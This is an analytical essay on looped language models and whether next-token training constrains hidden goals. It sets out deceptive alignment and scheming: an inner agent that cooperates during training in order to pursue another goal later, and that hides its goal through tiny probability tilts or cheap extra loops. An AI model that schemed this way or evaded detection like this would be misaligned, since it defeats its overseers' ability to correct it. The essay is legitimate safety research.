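The largest loop counts come from puzzle solvers. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained small looped networks with at most 16 loops on mazes and very hard Sudoku grids, then ran them for more than 1,024 loops, equivalent to over 40,000 layers. The looped network solved over 99% of the Sudoku grids, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network with 64 layers.

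The researchers propose that training creates attractors, which are states that nearby states move towards as the network loops. If the correct solution is an attractor, more loops bring the state closer to it. If a wrong answer is also an attractor, the network can settle there and more loops won't help. Reaching the record score therefore also required running the network from many random starting states and favouring the runs that had settled most completely.

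This is the best evidence that a looped network can use far more serial steps than it had in training, but it is weaker evidence about predictors of text. Each Sudoku grid has one correct solution, so the network can settle on it, after which further loops compute nothing new. The network also learned from correct solutions to a narrow class of puzzles, so it didn't have to predict varied human writing or simulate agents.

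Looped language models have had more trouble beyond their training depth, the range of loop counts at which their outputs were scored during training. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller Ouro model for eight loops, twice as many as in training, and its GSM8K score fell by 20.47% from its peak.

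They traced the problem to where a network rescales its internal numbers. If it rescales them only inside each layer, every loop adds to the state, which can grow until the output layers can't use it. If it rescales the whole state after each layer, the numbers stay within bounds but often settle into a state that gives poor answers. The researchers tested these explanations on small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. Their remedy penalizes small changes to the state that grow from one loop to the next during training, and varies the number of loops at random. This shrank the drop after eight loops to 8.26%.

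Extra loops can hurt a model even when it was trained with them. Yang and colleagues trained separate versions of LoopCoder-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 18 trillion tokens, each with a different number of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, the version without looping scored 43.0%, the two-loop version 64.4%, and the three-loop version 27.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to their method of running loops in parallel, which gives each token its neighbour's state instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm on every loop, while the benefit of looping shrinks.

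Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) support that diagnosis in *How to Loop Your Transformer*. They also found that the parallel method lost much of the benefit of looping, and they recovered it by changing how the model combines the current token with its neighbour's state. The three-loop collapse is therefore weak evidence against looping in general. But ordinary looping had limits too. In their experiments, which used up to 32 loops in the smallest models, the gains from adding loops eventually levelled off, reversed or gave way to unstable training. With more training data, the models could generally use more loops before this happened.

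### What the large laboratories have disclosed

Large companies publish research on looped language models. Ekbote and colleagues did their work at Meta, with models of up to a billion parameters. ByteDance's Seed team helped build Ouro, which anyone can download. Neither paper shows that a company uses looping in its main products.

Claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is recurrent are rumour. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) discusses recurrent depth in connection with the model but refers to "architecture rumors". Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* treats this kind of recurrence as having arrived in a real system. Both are commentaries by outsiders rather than technical descriptions from OpenAI. Astra's strong benchmark results don't settle whether it is recurrent, because an ordinary model could also achieve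 them with more layers, more training or longer written reasoning.

### What stays bounded

A looped model can in principle run for as many steps as its users allow, which brings it close to sense (a) of unbounded compute, uncapped steps. But its memory doesn't grow with those steps. Huginn's state for one token has 5,280 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each, however many times it loops. A Turing machine can always move to blank tape, but a looped model has to overwrite its own state. If it loops without reading or writing anything new, it must eventually repeat an earlier state, because a fixed number of bits has finitely many arrangements.

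In a comment on Arike's post, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that some tasks require a long list of intermediate results and then a comparison of all of them. A model that writes out its reasoning can make the list as long as it needs and refer back to it, while a model that only loops eventually runs out of space. Developers may therefore use loops alongside written reasoning instead of replacing it. Huginn's results support this, since it gained more on GSM8K from writing out its steps than most of the ordinary models in the comparison did.

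No real system meets sense (b), which also requires training to have pushed the loss as low as it can go. Every extra loop adds computation to training, so the available compute limits both the number of loops and the amount of text. Training also doesn't score what a model does when it runs more loops than it was trained with. Extra loops wouldn't make the predictions of a fully trained predictor with no loop limit worse on average, because it could always leave a good answer unchanged. Ouro's decline at eight loops shows how far it is from such a predictor.

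No looped network can reach sense (c), the mathematical ideal, however long it runs, because such a network applies one learned procedure to a state of limited size instead of running every program.

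## What does next-token loss still constrain when a model can compute for as long as it likes?

Next-token loss penalises any departure from the true probabilities of the next token, however the model arrived at its prediction. A model that loops a thousand times before shifting a prediction towards some goal gets the same loss as a model that makes the same shift in a single pass. Much of the objective-based argument therefore still holds without a fixed limit on compute.

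| Step | Does it need a limit on compute? |
|---|---|
| Training scores the model's probabilities against text that already exists | No |
| The true probabilities have the lowest average loss, so tilting a prediction towards a goal raises the loss | No |
| Training finds such tilts and removes them | No, though it needs enough training, and a model short of compute will keep more errors |
| A preference that fits some texts spoils predictions in others, so training ties it to its context | No |
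| Changing one prediction to make a later token easier earns nothing | No |
| Nothing goal-directed builds up inside the model without affecting its predictions | Yes, or some other reason why spare machinery is scarce |
| The model computes in use as it did in training | Automatic at fixed depth, but a looped model must also keep to loop counts that training covered |

### Why a tilted prediction always costs something

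A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best average score by reporting them, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a weather forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and they know the chance of rain is 60%. Reporting 60% scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but reporting 100% scores 0.6, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

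The logarithmic score in next-token loss is strictly proper. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next after some text, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and the model can't change it. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The number of loops doesn't appear in the formula. More loops can help a model work out p, but they don't reduce the loss from a q tilted away from p.

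The loss for a whole body of text averages this over every context, weighted by how often the context appears. The same tilt therefore adds more loss in a common context than in a rare one, and none in a context that never appears.

porby's prediction-bias argument follows from this. A model can pursue a goal through its predictions only by making some of them differ from what the text alone supports. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* concludes that a predictor with no systematic errors has no room for instrumental behaviour of its own, because any such behaviour would show up as a bias in its probabilities.

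### Could a useful tilt hide in the noise?

porby has asked whether dangerous behaviour might need so little bias that nobody could tell it from ordinary error. The formula shows why this is a serious worry. The table gives the extra loss when the truth is 50/50, in nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms.

| Model's prediction | Extra loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50.1 / 49.9 | 0.000002 |
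| 51 / 49 | 0.0002 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.02 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.51 |

When a model tilts its probabilities slightly, the added loss grows with the square of the tilt, but the influence grows only in proportion to it. Tilting one 50/50 choice by ten percentage points adds 0.02 nats of loss and makes the favored option come up 0.1 more times on average. Tilting ten such choices by one point each has the same total effect but adds only 0.002 nats. A goal that a model could serve with many small tilts would therefore add much less loss than one that needs a few large ones.

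Such nudges are hard to detect from outside. If a model predicts 51/49 where the true odds are 50/50, a tester needs about 10,000 samples before the expected excess of 100 is twice the typical random variation. Detecting a tilt of 0.1 percentage points to the same standard takes about a million. With real text, the tester also doesn't know the true probabilities, because most long contexts occur only once.

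*Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes a way around this. The tester cuts texts in half, has the model write new second halves, and scores both the real and the generated endings with a reward function that represents a possible goal. A consistent difference in scores over many texts could mean the model is steering towards or away from that goal, or only that it is making mistakes. Nobody could check every possible goal, but porby suggests some are much more likely than others, and that making later tokens easier to predict is one of the most obvious candidates. porby expected these tests to find nothing in small models and thought a positive result would be very bad news.

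Training can detect smaller tilts than a tester can. Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens, so a tilt that affected only one token in a million would be scored about 800,000 times. That is more than enough times to reveal a one-point tilt, but slightly too few to reveal a tilt of a tenth of a point. This estimate assumes that the same mechanism causes the tilt each time, so that the corrections add up.

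Training can also reduce a small, consistent tilt in the predictions while larger errors remain, because it adjusts each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. A network short of capacity may still keep the tilt, because the weights that would correct it lower the loss more when used for something else. More compute per token should relieve some of that shortage, so on this point a compute limit weakens the case for goal agnosticism.

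But a bias is not necessarily a goal. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that fine-tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate on exam questions, and porby doesn't treat that as confirmation that the model had a goal.

### Chess and antichess

The *FAQ* gives a separate reason to think that a preference about the world wouldn't spread through the whole model. Suppose developers train a predictor on the games of one chess player and one antichess player. If the predictor applies the antichess player's preference for losing pieces to a chess game, it gives too much probability to moves that throw pieces away, and training weakens the preference's influence on chess predictions. The same preference predicts antichess games well, so training strengthens it there, and each preference ends up tied to its own game.

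If the model leaks 10% of its probability to moves that the chess player would never make, each real move gets only nine-tenths of the probability it should, which adds about 0.105 nats of loss per move. A 1% leak adds about 0.01 nats, fifty times as much as moving a 50/50 prediction by one percentage point. Giving probability to things that never happen adds much more loss than shifting the same amount between two things that often happen. So conflicting examples are good at removing crude leaks, but less good at removing a preference that only affects choices between plausible continuations.

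porby then adds go, other games, players of every skill level, everything else people have written, computer programs and records of physical experiments. Each addition is one more set of texts that a shared preference would have to fit. porby concludes that the probability of an unconditional preference growing step by step within such a broad training set is "effectively zero". No measurement supports that figure, and the argument works only if the preference affects predictions while it grows. A goal that left every training prediction unchanged would never conflict with an example.

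Extra compute doesn't weaken the cancellation. porby expects a more capable predictor to distinguish more and subtler conditions, which should keep the preferences of different characters further apart. But a model that can pick up subtle conditions might also be able to tell whether it is in training, and a hidden goal would depend on that ability.

### Why making later tokens easier earns no credit

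A predictor could also have a goal about prediction itself. In the *FAQ*, porby distinguishes a model that simply predicts well from one that wants to predict well. Only the second would make a prediction in order to improve later ones. It would have to bias its probabilities for an earlier token, which raises the loss on that token, and porby argues that training does nothing to offset this.

Suppose that at some point in a set of stories, half the writers begin a stock phrase and half begin something original. The model's total loss on the rest of the sentence is 1 nat after the stock opening and 5 nats after the original one, so the average is 3. That average would be lower if the stock phrase came up more often. But the model's predictions can't change how often it comes up during training, because the next context always contains the token that the writer actually used (teacher forcing).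 If the model shifts its prediction to 60/40 in favour of the stock phrase, its average loss on the opening rises by 0.02 nats, and its average loss on the rest is still 3.

The result would be different if the model continued from its own choices and training rewarded it for easy continuations. The same shift would then lower the average loss on the rest to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, a reduction about twenty times as large as the 0.02 nats. porby makes a similar contrast with reinforcement learning that rewards the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, which would clearly permit a desire to predict well.

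A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a LessWrong post about how far language models look ahead, gives an example with two predictors. The first must output the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and the second must output the 11th, 89, but the second is too weak to compute it from scratch. The first could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which encodes the 9th number, 34, in its decimals, so that the second only has to add 55 and 34. Training won't produce this behavior, because the second predictor receives the true 55 from the training data instead of the first one's output, and the extra decimals worsen the first one's score.

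The post calls this indifference to a prediction's effects "consequence-blindness". The exception is a self-fulfilling prediction, which can affect training if developers collect text that the model has influenced.

None of this depends on how much the model computes. A model with unlimited loops could work out which tokens would make the rest of a text easier to predict, but training on fixed text still wouldn't reward it for favouring them.

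### Later tokens do shape earlier computation

As with Haiku's rhymes, training can still encourage a model to prepare for later tokens internally, because an error at token 64 also adjusts how the model computes at token 32. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested how much this matters. It distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something now that is useful only later, from breadcrumbs, where whatever helps with the current token also happens to help later.

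To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically" by blocking the error at each token from adjusting the computation at earlier tokens. A myopic model can read its earlier results, but training doesn't shape those results for later use.

They first built an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. The model receives a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current one, but sometimes it has to add up a complicated function of each of the previous ten. A small model does best if it computes the function for each number as it arrives and stores the result, although this doesn't help with the current answer. In the most extreme version, the model needed the sum only 1% of the time, so each stored value had about a 90% chance of never being useful. Ordinary training still taught the model to compute the values in advance. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with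 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

The effect was much smaller in natural language. The table shows the loss for models with the design of GPT-2 and 124 million parameters.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current token, using the ordinary model's stored results | 3.26 |
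| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Blocking preparation raised the loss by 0.12 nats, far less than removing the earlier text did. Most of what these models gained from context therefore came from breadcrumbs, features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones. A model that could leave the preparation to another model and concentrate on the current token reached a loss of 3.26, only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. That difference is an estimate of how much preparation worsens the current prediction.

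That 0.02 is about how much the loss would rise if a 50/50 prediction became 60/40 at every token, so next-token training does make current predictions slightly worse when this improves later ones. This is an important qualification to porby's claim that each prediction is scored only on its own accuracy. But the lost accuracy doesn't push the text in any useful direction. The current prediction gets worse because the model is using some of its capacity to prepare for later ones, and no particular error at token 32 would help at token 64, where the model reads the real text. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* allows for this kind of preparation and says that the resulting errors don't appear to amount to a bias towards a goal.

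Pre-caching seems to increase with model size. Wu and colleagues also ran both kinds of training on existing models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

Commenters on that post attribute the sacrifice to limited capacity. If they are right, a model with unlimited compute could prepare for later tokens without making its current prediction worse. Loops might also change how much a model prepares. It could use spare loops on an easy token to prepare for a hard one, or it could wait and do the work when the hard token arrives. Wu and colleagues' models had no loops, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be larger.

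### Training may not find the best predictor

So far this section has described what lowers the loss, but training may not find it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple planning task that is easy to learn in principle, but on which teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor. This happens with both a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network. The paper gives preliminary evidence that models can learn the task when training replaces some of the real text with dummy tokens and has the model predict several tokens in advance.

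A model that fails this way makes bad predictions, but it doesn't necessarily have a goal. The failure still matters because the prediction-bias argument can't rule out a bias where training leaves large errors. Unlimited loops wouldn't necessarily help, because the model would still need to learn to use them.

*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that predicting several tokens at once mostly captures short-range patterns, and proposes changing the training objective so that models also predict a summary of the future text. These objectives give the model more reason to think ahead, but they still shouldn't reward it for changing what comes next as long as the future text comes from a fixed dataset.

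### Loops get credit for later loops

porby's posts date from before Huginn and Ouro, so applying the argument to these models takes some inference. The biggest difference is that next-token training is short-sighted across tokens but not across loops. Huginn's training, which traces the error back through the last eight loops, can change what the model does in loop 25 because of the effect on loop 32. The state after loop 25 could make a terrible prediction by itself, and training would still favour it if the later loops turned it into a good one.

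This weakens one of porby's reasons for expecting little instrumental behaviour, namely that no steps come between an output and its grade. A looped model can run dozens of steps before it is graded, and the early steps affect the grade only through the later ones. porby anticipated this in a short passage on the Universal Transformer in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. Letting the error flow between steps, porby wrote, "both permits and encourages" the learning of algorithms, and such a model effectively has to learn some process of gradual refinement or optimisation.

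The comparison with a game-playing system is limited because training controls a looped model's intermediate steps much more tightly. A system that wins or loses after a thousand moves gets one number at the end, and its training must work out from that which moves mattered. In a looped model, training calculates how each number in the state affected the loss, at least over the loops it traces, and does so for every token of text. The chain also ends in a prediction that training compares with real text. The model would most naturally learn a better way of working out the next token, which might include search but doesn't require a goal about the world.

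### Which loops the loss covers

Next-token loss can only penalise a prediction that training scores. For a looped model, the average extra loss from inaccurate predictions is:

extra loss = Σ w_r KL(p‖q_r)

q_r is the prediction after r loops, and w_r is the weight training gives it. In Ouro, w_r is the exit gate's probability of stopping after loop r. In Huginn, it is the share of training texts on which the model ran exactly r loops. This formula extends the standard one and is not a result from either team. It leaves out Ouro's extra term for spreading the gate's probability across loops.

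If Ouro's gate gives the first loop a weight of 0.2, changing only that loop's prediction from 50/50 to 60/40 raises the expected loss by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 nats. The same change would not affect the loss if training scored only the last loop.

Training Huginn with random loop counts puts some pressure on the model to keep its state usable along the way. Training scores only the last loop on each text, but the number of loops varies, and the repeated block has no input that shows how many remain. A state that would give a bad prediction after 20 loops therefore raises the loss on texts where the model stops at 20, even if it would have recovered by 32. A model that always ran 32 loops and was scored only at the end would have no such pressure.

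Even when training scores every loop, it scores only the prediction, not the whole state. This limits what the model can do through its early predictions, but it doesn't require everything in the state to serve the current one. In an artificial task, Wu and colleagues found that the final layer's state still contained values from earlier steps that the output layer did not use. These values were harmless, and some came from useful preparation, but they show that a state can contain information that has no effect on the score.

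### More loops in use than in training

An ordinary transformer runs through the same layers in training and in use, so only the text can be unfamiliar. Users can run a looped model for more loops than it ran in training, which takes it outside its training conditions even on a text it has seen before. If training never scored predictions made after 200 loops, those predictions have zero weight in the formula, so a tilt that appears only at 200 loops does not raise the loss.

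Including a few long runs in training only weakly discourages a model from skewing its predictions on long runs. Suppose the model runs 100 loops on one training text in a thousand, and at that depth it predicts 60/40 where it should predict 50/50. This raises the average loss by about 0.00002 nats per token, a tenth of the increase from predicting 51/49 instead of 50/50 at every depth.

The shared weights provide some indirect protection, because loop 200 runs the same block as loop 20. If the state has settled by the end of the training range, further loops will leave it almost unchanged, so a good prediction will stay good. The Sudoku networks seem to settle in this way, but Ouro's drop in accuracy at eight loops means we can't assume a language model will.

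If the model's state doesn't settle as it loops, a tiny error can grow. Suppose an error shifts a 50/50 prediction by 0.1 percentage points after 32 loops, which adds 0.000002 nats to the expected loss, and grows by 10% with each further loop. It would shift the prediction by about two points after 64 loops and nearly determine the answer by 96. The error would have barely affected the loss at the loop counts used in training.

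Nothing in this example makes the error serve a goal. In the *FAQ*, porby expects a predictor's behaviour to become increasingly chaotic far outside its training data, perhaps with scattered regions that resemble different agents but have no reason to share goals. It seems reasonable to expect the same of extra loops, and Ouro's decline looks more like a loss of accuracy than a change of purpose. But this expectation rests on what training tends to produce, because the loss doesn't penalize anything that happens at those depths.

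Developers can partly test for this by comparing a model's predictions at different loop counts. If the divergence between its predictions after 32 and 64 loops is at most 0.0002 nats on some text, no token's probability has changed by more than one percentage point. A model that passed this test on many texts would probably still be making the predictions it learned in training. But the test is least useful on problems too hard to solve in 32 loops. The extra loops are supposed to change the answers to those, so a large divergence could mean the model has either worked out something new or gone wrong.

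## Could a deeply recurrent predictor hold a hidden goal at no cost in loss?

In principle, a deeply recurrent predictor could hold a hidden goal without raising its loss. Next-token loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, so two networks that give the same probabilities on every training text have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. One might simply predict, while the other contains an inner agent that predicts well because it expects a chance to pursue some other goal after training. Skewing predictions toward that goal would raise the loss, but this agent doesn't skew them during training. Other features of the training process must therefore determine which network it produces.

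Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two of its five runs are training, and its developers can change it only after a training run. If it goes to B on the first run, they change it to want A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, they leave it unchanged, and it can reach B on the remaining three. A robot that wants B and knows all this therefore behaves in training exactly like one that wants A.

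"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent's goal must extend past the next update to its weights, the agent must have some idea of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A language model could easily meet the second condition, because people have written a lot about how developers train language models. The first is harder for a predictor to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think such long-lasting goals would most plausibly arise where the task rewards planning across episodes, and predicting a fixed text never rewards such planning. This point concerns the training objective, so it holds however long the model computes.

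If an inner agent formed and cooperated fully, training would mostly stop shaping its goal, because the goal would no longer affect the outputs. The paper describes the goal as "crystallizing". Only random drift and any penalty on running time or complexity would still act on it.

Even a tiny difference in loss could matter a lot. Suppose training worked like ideal Bayesian updating, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one predicts the data. If the plain predictor starts out three times as probable as the agent and they give identical predictions, it stays three times as probable. But if the agent's loss is 0.000001 nats per token higher, the odds against it grow by a factor of e^800,000 over Huginn's 800 billion training tokens. Real training adjusts one network step by step and doesn't compare finished networks. Still, the calculation shows why unlimited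 compute matters, since it could remove a small difference in loss that would otherwise count heavily against the agent.

### Extra reasoning as a cost

A deceptive inner agent has to predict the next token and also watch for a good moment to stop cooperating. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if total computation is fixed, watching leaves less time for prediction, so the agent may do worse at the training task. They therefore expect any penalty on running time to disfavor deceptive agents. But they add that on a complex task, watching for an opportunity might take little time compared with the task itself.

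Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer might save some parameters by having a simpler goal than an honest model, but it has to do extra reasoning. He thinks the extra reasoning probably matters more, though he isn't sure that either effect is large. He suggests that both could matter more early in training, when a weak model has less capacity to spare.

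Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways in which speed could affect what training selects. Slow reasoning might use resources that would have improved a model's score, or training might favour faster solutions even between models with equal scores. An ordinary transformer has no explicit pressure of the second sort, because every token takes the same number of layers and nothing rewards finishing early. It does have the first sort, because a hidden calculation that needs ten layers to itself in a 100-layer network leaves only 90 for prediction.

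Loops weaken that remaining pressure. If a prediction is as good after 16 loops as after 32, a hidden calculation can use the last 16 without making the prediction worse. Huginn gained little on standard benchmarks from its last 16 loops, so many of those loops may be nearly unnecessary for prediction, though perhaps not on hard problems. Even then, if a fully trained predictor can always run more loops, it has enough serial steps for both predicting and scheming.

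*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) suggests that recurrent networks are more likely to learn internal search, partly because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish its computations. It also suggests that pressure towards simplicity, which can come from weight-sharing, favours search because a short procedure for finding good answers can replace a long list of them. A looped transformer shares its weights across loops and has more time to compute, so on this account it has two features that favour learned search.

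The paper's toy model shows why varied data would add to this. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend across N different kinds of situation. It can use f(x) of them to build a search procedure that supplies x bits whenever the model runs, and spread the rest over the situations. The total applied to each situation is:

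(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000,000, and building a search procedure that supplies 20 bits uses 20,000 of that. With 100 kinds of situation, each kind gets 10,000 bits without the search and 9,820 with it, so the search isn't worth building. With 100,000 kinds, each gets 10 bits without the search and 29.8 with it. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model's computing power limits x, and extra loops raise that limit. Human writing is about as varied as training data gets, so a looped predictor may well learn to search. But the toy model doesn't determine what the search is for, and a predictor could use the search entirely to find the best forecast.

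### Would charging for loops restore the constraint?

Developers could bring back a cost for extra reasoning by adding a halting cost to the training loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × loops

Suppose a plain predictor needs eight loops for a token, and a network with an inner agent needs twelve to make the same prediction. If the penalty λ is 0.001 nats per loop, the four extra loops add 0.004 nats per token to the loss. Predicting about 54.5/45.5 on every 50/50 choice would add the same amount, and training can correct an error that large. If λ is zero, or if every token gets the same number of loops, the agent's extra reasoning adds nothing to the loss.

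| Training set-up | Charge for plain predictor | Charge with inner agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.001, model stops when ready | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| λ = 0, model stops when ready | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.001, always twelve loops | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |

Neither Huginn's training nor Ouro's charged the main network for its loops.

A halting penalty would restore only part of the old constraint. A fixed number of layers is a hard limit, but with a penalty of λ per loop, training would still favor four extra loops if they improved prediction by more than 0.004 nats. The penalty is also the same for each loop, however much the model computes in it. A looped model's internal state can hold thousands of numbers per token, so a hidden calculation might run alongside the prediction without extra loops. An agent also needn't deliberate at every token. Four extra loops on one token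 in a thousand would add an average penalty of only 0.000004 nats per token.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* adds that a time penalty should make internal search less likely, but where search does develop, the penalty favours goals that are quick to evaluate over the intended one. The paper compares this with human evolution. Children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, which takes far less thought than working out the effect on their chances of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, a predictor trained with a time penalty might learn to pursue a stand-in for accuracy that is quick to evaluate and happened to work on the training texts.

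How much capability the model loses depends on how well it can choose where to loop. Suppose 24 extra loops improve the prediction by 1 nat on one token in a hundred and don't help on the rest. Running them on every token adds a penalty of 0.024 nats per token for an average gain of only 0.01, so a model that has to treat all tokens alike would learn not to use them. A model that can pick out the right tokens incurs the penalty only on those, where it gains 1 nat, and so keeps nearly all the benefit. TaH2 gained from extra loops while stopping early on most tokens, which suggests that such selection is feasible.

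Very long calculations are harder to keep. At the same λ, a thousand loops add a penalty of 1 nat. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, becoming certain would reduce its loss on that token by only 0.69 nats, which is less than the penalty. Next-token loss gives the token no extra weight for being the answer to a difficult problem. Lowering λ to 0.00001 would reduce the penalty for a thousand loops to 0.01 nats, but the penalty for the inner agent's four extra loops would then be only 0.00004 nats. Developers who want a predictor that runs for a thousand loops would therefore have to penalize a hidden agent's extra reasoning just as lightly.

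### Could a hidden goal survive while it grows?

porby's main defence doesn't need a penalty on the finished agent. The *FAQ* accepts that some setting of a network's weights would contain a capable agent that hides its goals, and asks how training would ever reach it. An agent that has started to form a goal but can't yet recognise training will let the goal affect its predictions, and training will weaken it. It would have to survive that treatment for as long as it lacked the ability to hide.

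porby does describe a route by which it might happen. Training first finds a general-purpose optimiser that is very good at prediction and whose target would be trivial to change. As training goes on, a large share of all predictions comes to depend on it. It becomes capable enough to recognise that it is in training but makes no use of this. Then its target changes from predicting to something else, with accurate prediction kept up as a means to that end, so suddenly that training has no chance to push back.

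porby strongly doubts three parts of this story, and loops affect each of them differently.

**Whether training would find such an optimiser.** An unfinished LessWrong post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, gives a reason to share porby's doubt. Optimisation repeats the same step many times, but an ordinary transformer uses each weight only once per pass. It would have to learn the step separately at many depths, and nothing in gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, coordinates that learning. The author withdrew the argument after finding a paper in which transformers seemed to learn a kind of gradient descent internally, then reinstated it because the effect had appeared only in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. A footnote exempts looping architectures, which the author says "scare me a bit more". A looped model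 has to learn the step only once.

This brings a looped predictor closer to having a general optimiser, but the optimiser's target must also be easy to change. Carlsmith notes that people discussing scheming often imagine a mind with a "goal slot", whose contents training can change without changing the rest of the mind. He doubts that humans work that way. Much of what people do comes from habits, impulses and tastes that mix goals with skills, and a trained network might mix them too. If it does, turning it into a schemer would take many coordinated changes.

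**How fast the target could change.** Gradient descent takes small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny adjustment to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devoted to the far future. That seems unlikely, but he warns that intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable, as they were for people who thought eyes couldn't evolve. A small step can also have a larger effect in a looped model, because every loop uses the changed weights. If an update makes each loop amplify some internal signal by an extra 1%, the signal is 37% stronger after 32 loops. That makes a sudden change easier, though the loss would still reflect any effect on the scored predictions.

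The new agent's task is now strictly more complex, so porby expects some loss of accuracy that training could detect. Unlimited looping removes the part of this loss that comes from needing more serial steps. But the agent still takes up weights, which looping doesn't add, and its other values may interfere with its predictions. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for work on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob is a devoted supporter of animal rights who wants to give his wages to charity. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. An agent with unlimited time might work out exactly what Fred would do and copy him, so how much compute helps here depends on whether the agent can keep its values out of its work.

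The training objective gives a further reason to doubt the story. In one of Carlsmith's main arguments, training turns a model into a schemer because its existing goals don't quite match what training rewards. Scheming would fix the mismatch, since a schemer aims at a high score for its own reasons. He assumes throughout that the models are goal-directed in some sense. porby disputes that assumption for predictors. If a network only forecasts text, training can lower its loss by improving its forecasts directly, without the unnecessary step of adding a goal.

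A goal could still arise by accident and then prove useful. Carlsmith describes a model in which a long-term drive appears among many others and motivates a little scheming. Training then devotes more and more of the model's resources to the drive and the scheming because they improve the score. In a predictor, such a drive could develop from modelling people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require running something like human judgement, including internal motives, and that a system able to reason about optimisers could use the same mechanisms to optimise. More loops would let a predictor run such models of people for longer. But training would strengthen a modelled person's motive outside the context where it belongs only if that improved predictions there, and in most texts it would make them worse.

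porby also expects the goal-free solution to be easier to learn. Part of that expectation rested on efficiency, which matters less when loops are free. The rest still seems reasonable to me as an argument about what has to be learned: the hidden agent needs everything the plain predictor needs, plus a goal, an understanding of training and a policy for when to cooperate.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, however, argues that a deceptive agent can save space in its weights by working out parts of the training objective from its surroundings instead of storing the whole objective. That saving looks small for a predictor, because its objective is simple and it has to store knowledge of the world either way.

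The gradual-growth argument depends on a model becoming more capable only while training can still correct it. But users can run a finished looped model with more loops than it had in training, so a process too weak to plan during training might become strong enough afterwards. The process would still have to survive training without making predictions worse, and Ouro's decline at eight loops shows that extra loops don't reliably make a model more capable.

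### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Another argument for expecting hidden agents is based on the number of possible agents rather than how they would develop. In Carlsmith's version, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time and do equally well. This means more possible schemers than non-schemers get high scores, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

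Carlsmith gives some weight to an argument of this kind but doesn't accept the strict version, because training might favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many there are. Similarly, if we don't know whether a man prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, the number of restaurants of each type near his house is weak evidence about where he ate.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting arguments would also imply that neural networks can't generalise. If a network has learned its training examples perfectly and is given 100 new yes-or-no questions, there are about 10^30 possible patterns of answers, and only one is entirely correct. Counting patterns suggests that the network will do no better than chance, yet trained networks often do much better. A count is therefore uninformative until we know what training favours, but the objection doesn't show that training favours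 plain predictors over hidden agents.

In an exchange with Hubinger, Belrose went further and rejected the theoretical models behind many of these arguments. Some of those models describe a search over programs of every length, weighted toward short or fast ones. Belrose argued that deep learning instead adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and runtime. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, and that his criticism had never depended on the idealised search. Belrose didn't see how such a restriction would work.

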